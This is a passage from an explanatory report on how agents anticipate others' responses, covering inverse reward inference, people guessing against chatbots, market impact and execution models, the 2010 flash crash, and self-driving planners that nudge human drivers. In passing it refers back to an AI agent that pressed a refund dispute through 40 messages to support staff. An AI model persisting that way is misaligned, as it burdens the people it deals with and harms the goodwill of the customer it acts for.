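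The email example has a small version of the problem, because the noisy best-response formula uses only the product of $\lambda$ and the utilities. A recipient with $\lambda = 2$ and utilities of 0, 1 and 0.5 behaves exactly like one with $\lambda = -2$ and utilities of 0, −1 and −0.5, even though the second dislikes answering email and most often chooses the option they like least. A record of their replies therefore could not distinguish the two.

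Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second description, absurd as it seems. Reversing both the aims and the reasoning takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed description is about as simple as the sensible one. Some other absurd descriptions are even simpler, such as that a person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation. This part of the argument isn't a full proof, because the simplicity of a description depends on the programming language it is written in, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

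An agent that knew how someone would act in every situation could predict them without knowing their aims. Real agents see only part of a person's behavior, and different explanations of that part can lead to different predictions. For example, a customer who has ignored three emails may not want any contact, or may mean to answer and keep forgetting. A reminder would annoy them in the first case and help them in the second.

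Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that don't come from the observed behavior. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The agent could also ask the customer, but it would then have to assume that people know what they want and say so.

### Guessing against a machine

A responder's beliefs about an agent may depend simply on knowing that it is an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested this with the guessing game in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. In April 2024, 72 university students played for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The rules were the same both times, and nobody learned any results until the end.

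The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. The share who chose 0, the equilibrium, was 4.2% against people and 15.3% against the chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots than against people, by 18.2 on average, while those who guessed higher did so by an average of 7.3.

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six explained that the chatbots could reason their way to 0. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would pick 0 and share the prize. Both chatbots had picked 50 and got the game wrong in their explanations. Any guess below 50 would have beaten them, so the students' mistaken belief did not hurt their result in this game.

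The order of the rounds weakens the result. Every student faced the chatbots after playing against people, so some may have guessed lower because they understood the game better by then. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people came first, which left the most room for such learning. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks from 6 to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros holds up better, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but it is also uncertain with only 54 students.

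The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that people may respond differently to the same game once they know they are facing an AI. If they do, an agent can't safely predict people's responses to it from records of how people respond to each other, even when its own behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. People's expectations of AI are also likely to change. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which are long obsolete, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites findings that more capable models reason closer to equilibrium and less like human players. Students who guessed 0 in 2024 misjudged those chatbots, but the same guess might be right for more capable models.

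## How do traders plan around the price moves they cause?

Large investors have long planned around the responses of people they can't identify. When a fund buys a million shares, the price usually rises before the fund has finished buying, so the later shares cost more. This price change, which the fund's own orders cause, is called market impact. Traders can measure it, and many account for it in their plans.

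### Why a large order moves the price

Suppose sellers are offering 500 shares at $50.00 and another 500 at each of $50.01, $50.02 and $50.03. A buy order for 2,000 shares uses up all four offers, and the last 500 shares cost three cents more per share than the first 500. This price increase is a first-order effect because it would happen even if nobody noticed the order.

But other traders may notice the buying, suspect that the buyer knows something good about the company, and raise their prices. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modeled this reaction with three kinds of trader. An insider knows a share's true value, $v$. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price and take the other side of every trade, but they see only the total order, $y$, and can't tell how much of it came from the insider.

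The market makers start from a price $p_0$ and set the new price at their best estimate of $v$ given the total order. In equilibrium, this is

$$p = p_0 + \lambda y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}.$$

$\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the share's value, which measures how much the insider might know, and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The price moves more when the insider may know a lot, and less when random trading hides the insider's orders.

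The insider takes this rule into account. Buying $x$ shares earns $(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x$ on average, which is highest at $x = (v - p_0)/2\lambda$. If $\sigma_v$ is $2 and $\sigma_u$ is 10,000 shares, each share ordered moves the price by a hundredth of a cent. An insider who knows that the share is worth $3 more than its price should then buy 15,000 shares. The price rises by $1.50 on average, and the insider makes $22,500. An insider who ignored the reaction would buy 30,000 shares and expect to make $90,000. The order would push the price up by the full $3 on average, so the insider would make nothing on average.

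A pension fund that sells shares only because it needs cash moves the price by the same $\lambda$ per share, because the market makers can't see its motive. *Trading Across Fragmented Markets* finds evidence of this in real markets, where orders that brokers split among several exchanges move the price almost twice as much as orders sent to one exchange, even when the split orders come from ordinary retail investors. After 90% of these split trades, other traders cancel orders faster than any human could, and 45% are followed by aggressive orders in the same direction.

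### Choosing how fast to sell

A trader can reduce their impact on the price by selling in small pieces over several days, but the price may fall in the meantime for unrelated reasons. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) shows how to balance these two problems. Its method summarizes everyone's response in a few numbers, without modeling what any other trader believes or wants.

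A trader has $X$ shares to sell in $N$ periods of length $\tau$. Let $n_k$ be the number sold in period $k$ and $x_k$ the number still unsold afterward. The market price follows

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \sigma\sqrt{\tau}\,\xi_k - \gamma n_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a random shock and $\sigma$ is the share's volatility, the typical size of its price changes. The last term is permanent impact. Every share sold lowers the price by $\gamma$ for the rest of the sale. The trader actually receives

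$$\tilde{S}_k = S_{k-1} - \varepsilon - \frac{\eta}{\tau} n_k$$

per share. Here $\varepsilon$ covers fixed costs, such as fees, and the last term is temporary impact, which grows with the speed of selling and disappears by the next period.

The cost of the sale is the difference between what the shares were worth at the start and what the trader receives. Its average and variance are

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma X^2 + \varepsilon X + \frac{\tilde\eta}{\tau}\sum_k n_k^2, \qquad V = \sigma^2 \tau \sum_k x_k^2,$$

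with $\tilde\eta = \eta - \gamma\tau/2$. The first two terms of $E$ are the same for every schedule. The third is lowest when the trader sells the same amount each period, because squaring penalizes large sales. $V$ is lowest when the trader sells everything at once and has nothing left for the market to revalue.

Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimizes $E + \alpha V$, where $\alpha$ measures how much the trader dislikes uncertainty. Setting the derivative with respect to each $x_k$ to zero gives

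$$x_{k-1} - 2x_k + x_{k+1} = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2\tau^2}{\tilde\eta}\,x_k.$$

The solution that starts at $X$ and ends at zero at time $T$ is

$$x_k = X\,\frac{\sinh\big(\kappa(T - t_k)\big)}{\sinh(\kappa T)}, \qquad \kappa \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\eta}},$$

where $t_k$ is the time at the end of period $k$. This is a curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off. A larger $\kappa$ means a faster start. More volatility or more dislike of uncertainty raises $\kappa$, and more temporary impact lowers it. Permanent impact makes the sale more expensive but hardly changes the schedule.

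In their example, a trader has five days to sell a million shares priced at $50, in a stock with a daily volume of 5 million. Their parameters give these results for three schedules, with $\alpha$ set at one millionth per dollar for the last:

| Schedule | Shares sold each day, in thousands | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first day | 1,000 | $2,562,500 | $0 |
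| Equal daily sales | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | $662,500 | about $1,041,000 |
| Lowest $E + \alpha V$ | 458, 252, 142, 86, 62 | about $911,000 | about $603,000 |

The fast sale costs almost four times as much on average as the slow one. Its standard deviation is zero only because, in the model, the whole first sale goes through before the price can change for other reasons. The third schedule costs about $249,000 more than equal sales but removes over 40% of the uncertainty.

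Almgren and Chriss set the impact parameters by rules of thumb. For example, they assumed that selling each 1% of daily volume temporarily lowers the price by the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). They also assumed that the market responds the same way throughout the sale, so the trader can fix the schedule in advance. If other traders notice the pattern on the second day and start selling ahead of the fund, the parameters no longer apply. Impact in the model is also proportional to the amount sold, so the best schedule for 10 million shares has the same shape as the one for a million, which they admit is doubtful.

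### The square-root law

Measurements of real orders show that impact grows more slowly than in proportion to size. If an order of $Q$ shares trades in a stock with daily volume $V_D$ and daily volatility $\sigma_D$, the price moves by about

$$I \approx c\,\sigma_D\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V_D}},$$

where $c$ is close to 1. With a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 4% moves it by about 0.4%. The larger order still costs eight times as much in total, because the trader pays twice the impact on four times as many shares.

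Researchers have argued about whether the exponent is one half everywhere or varies from stock to stock. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that identified each trading account. They treated an account's consecutive market orders in the same direction as pieces of a single large order. The exchange changed its systems in 2015 and reassigned the codes, so the researchers counted each stock separately before and after the change, which gave 2,299 cases.

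The exponent averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Sato and Kanazawa then ran the same analysis on simulated prices that followed an exact square root and got the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.062. So their method slightly underestimates the exponent, and the corrected average is 0.500. Nearly all of the variation between stocks could be sampling error. The 1,293 most active traders also had exponents close to one half on average, but the individual estimates were much less precise. Two well-known theories predict that the exponent depends on how order sizes are distributed in each stock, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship.

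They had to infer which orders belonged together, and their results cover one exchange. *Beyond the square root* (2014) presents evidence that a logarithm describes impact better than a square root, and that impact also depends on participation rate, the order's share of trading while it is being carried out. The reason for the square root is also unsettled, though a trader can use the law without knowing it. Kyle's model explains impact through inference about hidden information, but it predicts impact proportional to size, so such inference can't be the whole explanation, at least in that simple form. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo data to argue for a mechanical origin. It finds that the impact of each small piece of an order also grows with the square root of the piece's size, then fades over time, and that these two patterns produce the law for the whole order.

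### Why backtests overstate profits

Traders often test a strategy with a backtest, which calculates what it would have earned at recorded prices. Those prices resulted only from other people's orders, so in the backtest, the strategy can buy any amount without moving the price.

Suppose a program finds stocks that will rise by an average of 0.3% before the end of the day. It trades one with a volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $100 million. In a backtest, a $1 million purchase makes $3,000 and a $4 million purchase makes $12,000.

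Under the square-root law with $c = 1$, the $1 million purchase pushes the price up by 0.2% by the time it is complete. The program pays about two thirds of that increase on average, or 0.13% extra per share. If the price has recovered by the time the program sells, the sale costs another 0.13%, which leaves about $330 of the $3,000. For the $4 million purchase, the price impact costs twice as much per share, and the program loses about $9,300. The most profitable purchase is about $560,000, and it makes about $560. A developer who trusted the backtest would keep increasing the order size long after larger orders had started to lose money.

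Traders usually account for their own price impact by subtracting an estimate of it from every simulated trade. This covers the market's average response, but not a response that changes as others learn the strategy. A responsive simulator goes further by filling an artificial market with programs that see the strategy's orders and trade in response. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. The results depend on whether the simulated traders respond as real ones would, which is hard to check for orders larger than anyone has placed.

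A trading agent that runs on a language model has the same problem, and a backtest can also overstate its performance for a second reason. The model's training text may include news about how those prices later moved, so its forecasts may look better than they are. Paper trading, in which the agent follows live prices but sends no real orders, removes the second problem but still leaves out the agent's own effect on prices.

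Copies of one model may also read the same news and reach the same conclusion. One agent buying 0.04% of a stock's daily volume would move the price by 0.04%. If 100 agents each buy that much, together they buy 4% of the volume and move the price by 0.4%, ten times as much. Their shared forecast is then performative, because acting on it helps make it come true.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

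At 2:32 p.m. in New York on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

By 2:45, the E-mini had fallen by more than 5%. The exchange's safety system then stopped trades for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. By 3:06 it was almost back where it had started. Many individual shares fell later and further. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent while the E-mini was already rising.

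Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded in a joint report that September that the sale had set off the crash. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser, explains how they reached that conclusion. On the morning of the crash, standing orders to buy totaled about 100,000 E-mini contracts. By 2:40 p.m. they had fallen to 15,000, and about four minutes later to roughly 1,000. Yet for most of the afternoon the number of orders close to the current price had stayed steady and the gap between buying and selling prices had stayed small, so traders who watched only those figures would have seen little wrong.

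High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, at first bought from the fund and other large sellers, but after a few minutes they began to sell too. They also passed contracts quickly back and forth among themselves, which raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. This made volume a poor guide to how much the fund's program should sell. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders doubled that volume by trading with one another, the program would try to sell 1,800.

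The fund had already used a better method for a sale of similar size, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that way, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

The square-root law would not have predicted the crash. Figures in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) imply that about 4.4 million contracts traded that day, so the fund's order was about 1.7% of the volume. Even with a daily volatility of 4%, the law gives an impact of only about half a percent. It describes average orders, not one that a program sells this quickly while buyers are leaving. Kyle and Obizhaeva, in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, also found that the price fell further than their own impact model predicted, and they suggest that the speed of the selling may have worsened the fall.

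### Disputes over the cause

Early critics of the regulators' account pointed out that the fund sold half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. Berman replied that although the individual sales did not line up with the price moves, the order changed how other traders behaved, and those changes took several minutes to spread. The timing therefore doesn't clear the fund, but it makes the fund's share of the blame harder to measure.

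Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000 and found that together they rarely held more than 3,000 contracts. That was too few to have caused or prevented the fall unless they had traded very differently, although their selling did make it worse. They seem to have traded in the same way as on the three days before, but net selling by large sellers during the fall was about 15 times its usual level, and the same policies had different results. A model trained on ordinary days would have had little data on such heavy selling, just as the purchasing agent had none on ten low offers in a row.

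*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* puts more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage, the practice of buying in one market and selling in another until the prices match. When traders stop doing this, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article by the same researchers, share prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. The breakdown may explain why the order did so much damage, though the order could still have started the trouble.

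In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders and canceling them before anyone can accept them. Spoofing works only if other traders react to the false orders. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea doesn't establish that his orders caused the crash, and the regulators' explanation fits the data without his orders.

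Individual shares collapsed because of another reaction. In interviews, trading firms told Berman's colleagues that they had stopped trading because prices were moving so fast that they couldn't tell whether their data were wrong. Each firm had a sensible rule for when to pause, but many paused at about the same time. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. They then rose by more than 25% in five minutes, so buyers who had trusted the price would have made a large profit.

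### What carries over to a dispute with one person

Despite the crash, markets are an unusually good place to predict reactions. Thousands of people and programs respond to an order, usually without knowing who placed it, and their individual quirks largely cancel out. The most important outcome is a price, which everyone can see within seconds. Data are also plentiful. Sato and Kanazawa included only stocks with more than 100,000 large orders. A trader can also test the response with a small order, and usually loses little.

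The agent in the refund case had none of these advantages. A few support staff decided the outcome, and one bad-tempered employee could change it. The agent couldn't measure how annoyed they were or run the same dispute 100,000 times. Even a law that perfectly predicted how the average customer-service desk reacts might have been badly wrong about this one.

The traders' main technique, splitting a large order, would also have made matters worse for the agent. Splitting helps traders because others in the market can't easily connect the pieces, but the support staff could see that all 40 messages came from one customer. A single complete request would probably have lost the agent less goodwill than the same request in 40 parts.

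The agent could still use Almgren and Chriss's approach. They make the cost of each step depend on how much the trader sells and how quickly, and they compare whole schedules before the first sale. If the agent had compared sending one message with sending 40 in this way, even a rough guess at the staff's patience would have given it a reason to stop early.

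## How do self-driving cars plan around drivers who respond to them?

A driver usually responds to another car by slowing down, speeding up, changing lanes or carrying on, and does so within seconds. Because these responses are few and quick, researchers have been able to build detailed models of them and test the models in simulators.

Suppose a self-driving car's lane ends in 100 meters. In the next lane, cars are moving at 5 meters per second with 8 meters between them. The self-driving car needs 11 meters to merge safely, so another driver has to make room. If the driver behind the nearest gap slows by 1 meter per second, the gap will be big enough in three seconds. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a human in this position would start nudging into the next lane to get that driver to slow down.

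### Planning around cars that never make room

The traditional method predicts where the other cars will go, then looks for a path that avoids them. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a recent planner of this kind, SPDM, for comparison. SPDM generates many possible paths in the car's own lane and the lanes beside it, simulates each one assuming that every other car will keep its current speed, and ranks them by collisions, progress and comfort. In the merge, this assumption keeps the predicted gap at 8 meters. Every path into the next lane looks unsafe, so the car drives to the end of its lane and stops.

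Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*, a study of robots moving through pedestrian crowds. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

Uncertainty about the other cars' speeds is part of the cause. If the planner allows for each car going 1 meter per second faster or slower than expected, then after four seconds the car in front of the 8-meter gap could be 4 meters further back and the car behind it 4 meters further forward, leaving no gap. However, *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. In the merge, a perfect prediction of what the other drivers will do if left alone still gives a gap of only 8 meters,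 which is too small, so the planner has to predict that one of them will make room.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* tested a robot among pedestrians, using a planner that models people as cooperative. At about one person per square meter, the planner did about as well as humans who steered the robot by remote control. A leading planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

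But predicting everyone jointly takes a lot of computation. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) estimates that a planner that samples joint paths needs on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples to cover the possibilities for $n$ agents over $T$ steps. For three agents and five steps, that is about a billion. Modeling the robot and the people separately takes much less computation, but it tends to make the robot either too cautious or too aggressive.

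### Counting on the driver's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treated driving as a leader-follower game. If $x_0$ is the current state of the traffic and $u_H^*(x_0, u_R)$ is the human driver's best response to a plan $u_R$, the car chooses the plan that maximizes its own reward, $R_R$, given that response:

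$$\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big).$$

The planner predicts a driver's response from an estimate of that driver's reward. The estimate comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the aims that best explain recorded human driving. These might include making progress, staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars.

In the merge, the planner compares waiting with moving over. If the car waits, the driver behind the gap does best to keep going, but if it moves over, the driver does best to slow down, because a collision would be far worse than losing a second. The planner therefore predicts that moving over will work. Similarly, in a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind the driver, while one that predicts that the driver will brake in response merges ahead.

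The planner also found tactics that nobody had programmed. It backed up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first, and it blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third.

The method assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), a review of this line of work, lists this as an approximation, along with the assumption that the robot knows the person's reward. A driver looking at a phone does not know the car's plan and will not slow down for the car.

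### What happened with human drivers

Sadigh and colleagues concluded from a user study that their car could get people to respond as intended. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that only eight people took part, driving in a simulator that showed the road from above, sometimes attentively and sometimes distracted. Sadigh's team compared average paths mostly by eye and systematically analyzed only coarse outcomes, such as whether the human yielded.

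Scarì and colleagues say that most later tests with people have also been limited. Some report a single trial. In one of the most thorough, 24 people rated how safe and comfortable they felt while researchers recorded their brain activity, but each person met the automated car only three times.

Scarì and colleagues tested Sadigh and colleagues' planner in a highway merge. Two people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove at the same time. They believed they were always interacting with each other, but in half the trials the other car was automated. The participants pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and the headsets tracked how often they checked on the other car. Scarì and colleagues report that these measures can reveal critical differences in drivers' experience, which a count of collisions would miss. For example, a driver may avoid a collision by braking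 for a merging car but still resent it or feel endangered by it.

*Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) describes simulated drives in which another planner swapped lanes with a human driver before the road ran out. In one run, the car accelerated and went first while the human braked. In another, both accelerated, and the human persisted and cut in front.

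### A separate prediction for every plan

That planner learns from data how people respond, rather than assuming a best response, and makes a new prediction for each plan the car considers. If the car brakes, the human will probably speed up to pass in front, and if the car accelerates hard, the human will probably slow down. In one example, the best plan was to wait briefly and then accelerate, because waiting gave the car time to see what the human would do.

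Researchers call predictions of other drivers' behavior ego-conditioned when they depend on the plan of the "ego" vehicle, the one doing the planning. This creates a circular problem, because the car needs the predictions to choose the plan they depend on. Self-driving cars usually handle this by generating many candidate plans, predicting the response to each, and comparing the results.

Iterative best response handles the same circular dependence by updating each path in turn. The car picks its best path given what it expects the driver to do, then computes the driver's best path given its own, and repeats. If the paths stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the car nor the driver could do better by changing course alone.

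BIBeR, the planner in *Driving is a Game*, combines this process with a learned predictor. It starts with 128 possible paths for the car and five for each vehicle nearby, all four seconds long. The predictor gives each of the other vehicles' paths a probability without considering the car's plan. BIBeR then adjusts the weight $w$ of every path over ten rounds:

$$w^{k+1} = w^k e^{cR}.$$

$R$ is the path's reward for progress and comfort, minus penalties for coming close to or hitting others on the paths they are likely to take. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in its model of each driver's reactions. At $c = 0$, a driver's weights don't change, so the original prediction stays the same.

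A simplified version of the merge shows what the rounds do. Suppose the car can merge or wait, and the driver can slow down or keep going. Merging is worth 1 to the car, keeping going is worth 0.5 to the driver, and a collision subtracts 3 from each of their totals. Waiting and slowing down are worth 0. The predictor gives a 60% chance that the driver will slow down, and the car starts with equal weights on its two paths.

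A planner that stops at the prediction values the merge at $1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.2$ and waits. With $c = 1$, the first round lowers the weight on merging to 45%. But even a 45% chance of a merge makes it a bad choice for the driver to keep going, so the predicted chance that they slow down rises to 78%. The merge now has a positive value, so its weight rises. By the end of the third round, the weight is 71% and the predicted chance that the driver slows down is 98%. If that predicted chance had started at 30% instead of 60%, the weight on merging would have fallen to 4% after three rounds.

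The predicted chance that the driver will yield rose from 60% to 98% during this calculation, although the driver did nothing. It rose because the modeler assumed certain payoffs and assumed that the driver had noticed the car.

### Who moves first in real traffic

The leader-follower game assumes that one driver acts and the other responds. When both choose at once, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium. To find out which happens on real roads, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined 11,879 interactions from six datasets of traffic recorded on roads including highways, city streets and roundabouts. They identified when each vehicle's speed began to depart from what the road alone would explain. If all the vehicles' changes began within 0.4 seconds of each other, they counted the changes as simultaneous.

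Depending on the dataset and the type of interaction, the vehicles changed speed simultaneously in 34% to 59% of cases and sequentially in 34% to 55%. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed its speed. Simultaneous changes were more common than sequential ones in the 3,296 merges in five of the six datasets. At least 80% of the sequential cases kept a stable order throughout, which is consistent with one vehicle leading and the other following. No single game describes all of this traffic, so a planner that always treats its own car as the leader will often be wrong.

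The two patterns can be hard to tell apart. About 64% of the detected responses came within 0.4 seconds, so some of the "simultaneous" changes may be quick reactions.

A car that moves first also doesn't necessarily influence the other driver. Li and colleagues found that the second vehicle responded in only about 41% of the cases they could assess. In the others, it had already begun to change its speed. They excluded cases with no response within two seconds, so the 41% is not the chance that a driver will respond to a merge. Even a driver who brakes just after a car edges over may be braking for another reason, such as a queue ahead.

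### Tests in which the other cars can't react

Developers test most planners in simulators, and in the simplest tests the other vehicles follow recorded paths. Suppose a human merged in the recording and the driver behind slowed down to make room. In the replay, that driver slows down at the same moment whatever the planner does. If the self-driving car merges two seconds earlier than the human did, the recorded driver runs into it. If the car hesitates, the driver still makes room for a vehicle that isn't there. The test favors planners that copy the original driver, and Scarì and colleagues point out that it can't measure how well a car interacts with others.

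Many simulators offer responsive traffic controlled by the intelligent driver model, a fixed formula that sets each car's speed mainly by its distance from the car in front. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this formula a poor imitation of human drivers. They also tested BIBeR in traffic controlled by SMART, a model that learned to drive from recordings and responds more like a person.

The choice of traffic changed which planner did better. These are the scores, out of 100, on 30 difficult lane changes:

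| Planner | Traffic follows a formula | Traffic learned from people |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM, which ignores reactions | 84.07 | 63.40 |
| BIBeR | 81.17 | 70.03 |

BIBeR and SPDM start from the same candidate paths, so they differ only in how they choose among them. A variant of BIBeR that first discards paths likely to hit other cars if those cars kept a constant speed scored 84.53 in formula-driven traffic, barely above SPDM. A developer who tested only in that traffic would have seen little reason to model reactions.

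The advantage disappeared in routine driving, where BIBeR scored 86.50 and SPDM 89.50 on a random selection of situations with learned traffic. Most of the time, other drivers don't need to make room, and a planner that reasons about reactions can make more kinds of mistakes.

A car can score high in the lane-change test without changing lanes, because the score also rewards safety and comfort. PDM-Closed, an older planner that can't change lanes, scored 54.06 in learned traffic, while DTPP, which does predict how others will respond to its plans, scored 45.94.

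### Edging over to find out

When a planner can't predict whether a driver will yield, it can test the driver's response. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later paper on Sadigh and colleagues' method, describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. Probing like this gave the car more information about a driver's style or attention than watching did.

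*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that uses a learned model, a small version of SMART, to probe other drivers. The planner generates many slightly different plans for the car. For each group of similar plans, the model produces several possible futures, one step at a time, so that the simulated drivers can respond to what the car has just done. The planner then averages the cost of each plan over these futures, with a heavy penalty when the collision risk passes a threshold.

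The planner probes other drivers because uncertainty about them raises its estimate of risk, even though it gets no separate reward for learning about them. In the merge, a plan that stays in the middle of the lane would not show what the other driver intends, so moving over later would remain risky. If the car edges over first, the driver will either clearly slow down or clearly not, and in both cases the car can choose its next move more safely.

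Mustafa and colleagues compared this planner with four simpler ones that used the same prediction model. The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. In one test, the car merged into the next lane, and in another, it merged from an on-ramp while a vehicle approached.

| How the planner predicts others | Merged into next lane | Collided at on-ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Without considering its own plan | 37.5% | 10% |
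| Given only its previous plan | 56.25% | 25% |
| Given each plan, but only the likeliest response | 62.5% | 20% |
| Given each plan, with fixed odds for each response | 56.25% | 15% |
| Given each plan, with odds that change along the way | 75% | 0% |

The paper reports 20 runs of each test, but the merge rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, which would fit 16 runs better. Either way, the sample is small. A planner that collides in 10% of runs would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision.

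### When the driver doesn't yield

All three planners in the middle of the table predicted that others would react to them, and all three collided more often at the on-ramp than the planner that ignored reactions. The differences amount to a few crashes, but Mustafa and colleagues attribute them to the planners' assumption that their own car leads and everyone else adapts, which made them overestimate how cooperative the approaching driver would be.

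Recorded traffic can teach a model the same mistake. People tend to merge where the driver behind has already eased off or waved them in. A model trained on these recordings learns that drivers usually yield to merging cars, just as the purchasing agent learned that suppliers usually accept low offers. The model may then predict that merging will make a driver yield, even though people in the recordings often merged because the driver was already yielding. Mustafa and colleagues didn't test how much of the overconfidence came from this.

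One defense is to keep checking the response model against what the driver does. BIBeR compares each driver's movement with two forecasts, the original and one that includes reactions, and uses Bayes' rule to update its confidence $c$ in the second. If the confidence is 50% and the driver's latest movement is three times as likely under the original forecast, the confidence drops to 25% and the planner relies more on the original forecast. In the simplified merge, a planner with no confidence in the driver's reactions would wait.

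Distelzweig and colleagues found that this check left more time before a possible collision, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other parts of the score. The check also depends on the driver doing something informative early enough, because learning that the driver won't slow down is much less useful when the car is already halfway into the lane.

Another defense is to cap the risk a plan may carry, however attractive the plan is otherwise. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a car that tries to persuade a driver to let it cross an intersection first. The car prefers plans with at least a 98% chance of keeping the two vehicles 7.5 meters apart. In simulation, it got through first in 87.8% of 1,000 runs in which the driver initially intended to go first. The simulated driver always gave way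 once the car seemed determined to go first, and the car was designed on that assumption.

He and colleagues then gave the car wrong assumptions about the driver. When the driver had only a 30% chance of changing their mind at each opportunity but the car still assumed 100%, the car went first in 78.1% of runs, without a collision. When the driver was always willing but the car assumed 95%, it never went first, because the remaining 5% exceeded the 2% limit and the car stopped trying to persuade the driver. At 98%, it had still succeeded in 78.9% of runs, so a small change in an estimate that nobody can measure precisely made the car always wait.

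The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety because no human took part and the simulated driver followed the same model that the planner used, except for that one number.

A risk limit also depends on the response model, which is used to calculate the risk. All the planners that Mustafa and colleagues compared had the same penalty for a high chance of collision, but three still crashed more often than the planner that ignored reactions, because they underestimated that chance. A safer rule for the merge would require the car to keep enough room to return to its own lane if the other driver keeps going, whatever the model predicts. The car could still edge over to see whether the driver makes room, although drivers who learn that it always backs off may stop doing so.

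## What do people do once they know a machine will give way?

A driver who knows that a self-driving car always backs off can cut in without watching how it moves, because they expect it to brake. They are reacting to the car's policy, which they may have learned weeks earlier or heard about from a friend. A planner that predicts only how people will respond to its next move can miss this.

### Crossing the street as a game of chicken

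In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) argues that pedestrians play a version of this game with cars whenever they cross without a traffic signal. Both want to go first without a collision, but the pedestrian has far more to lose. An earlier summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), notes that pedestrians usually wait even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

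Suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, being hit costs 99, and waiting is worth 0. If the car yields with probability $p$, stepping out is worth

$$p - 99(1 - p)$$

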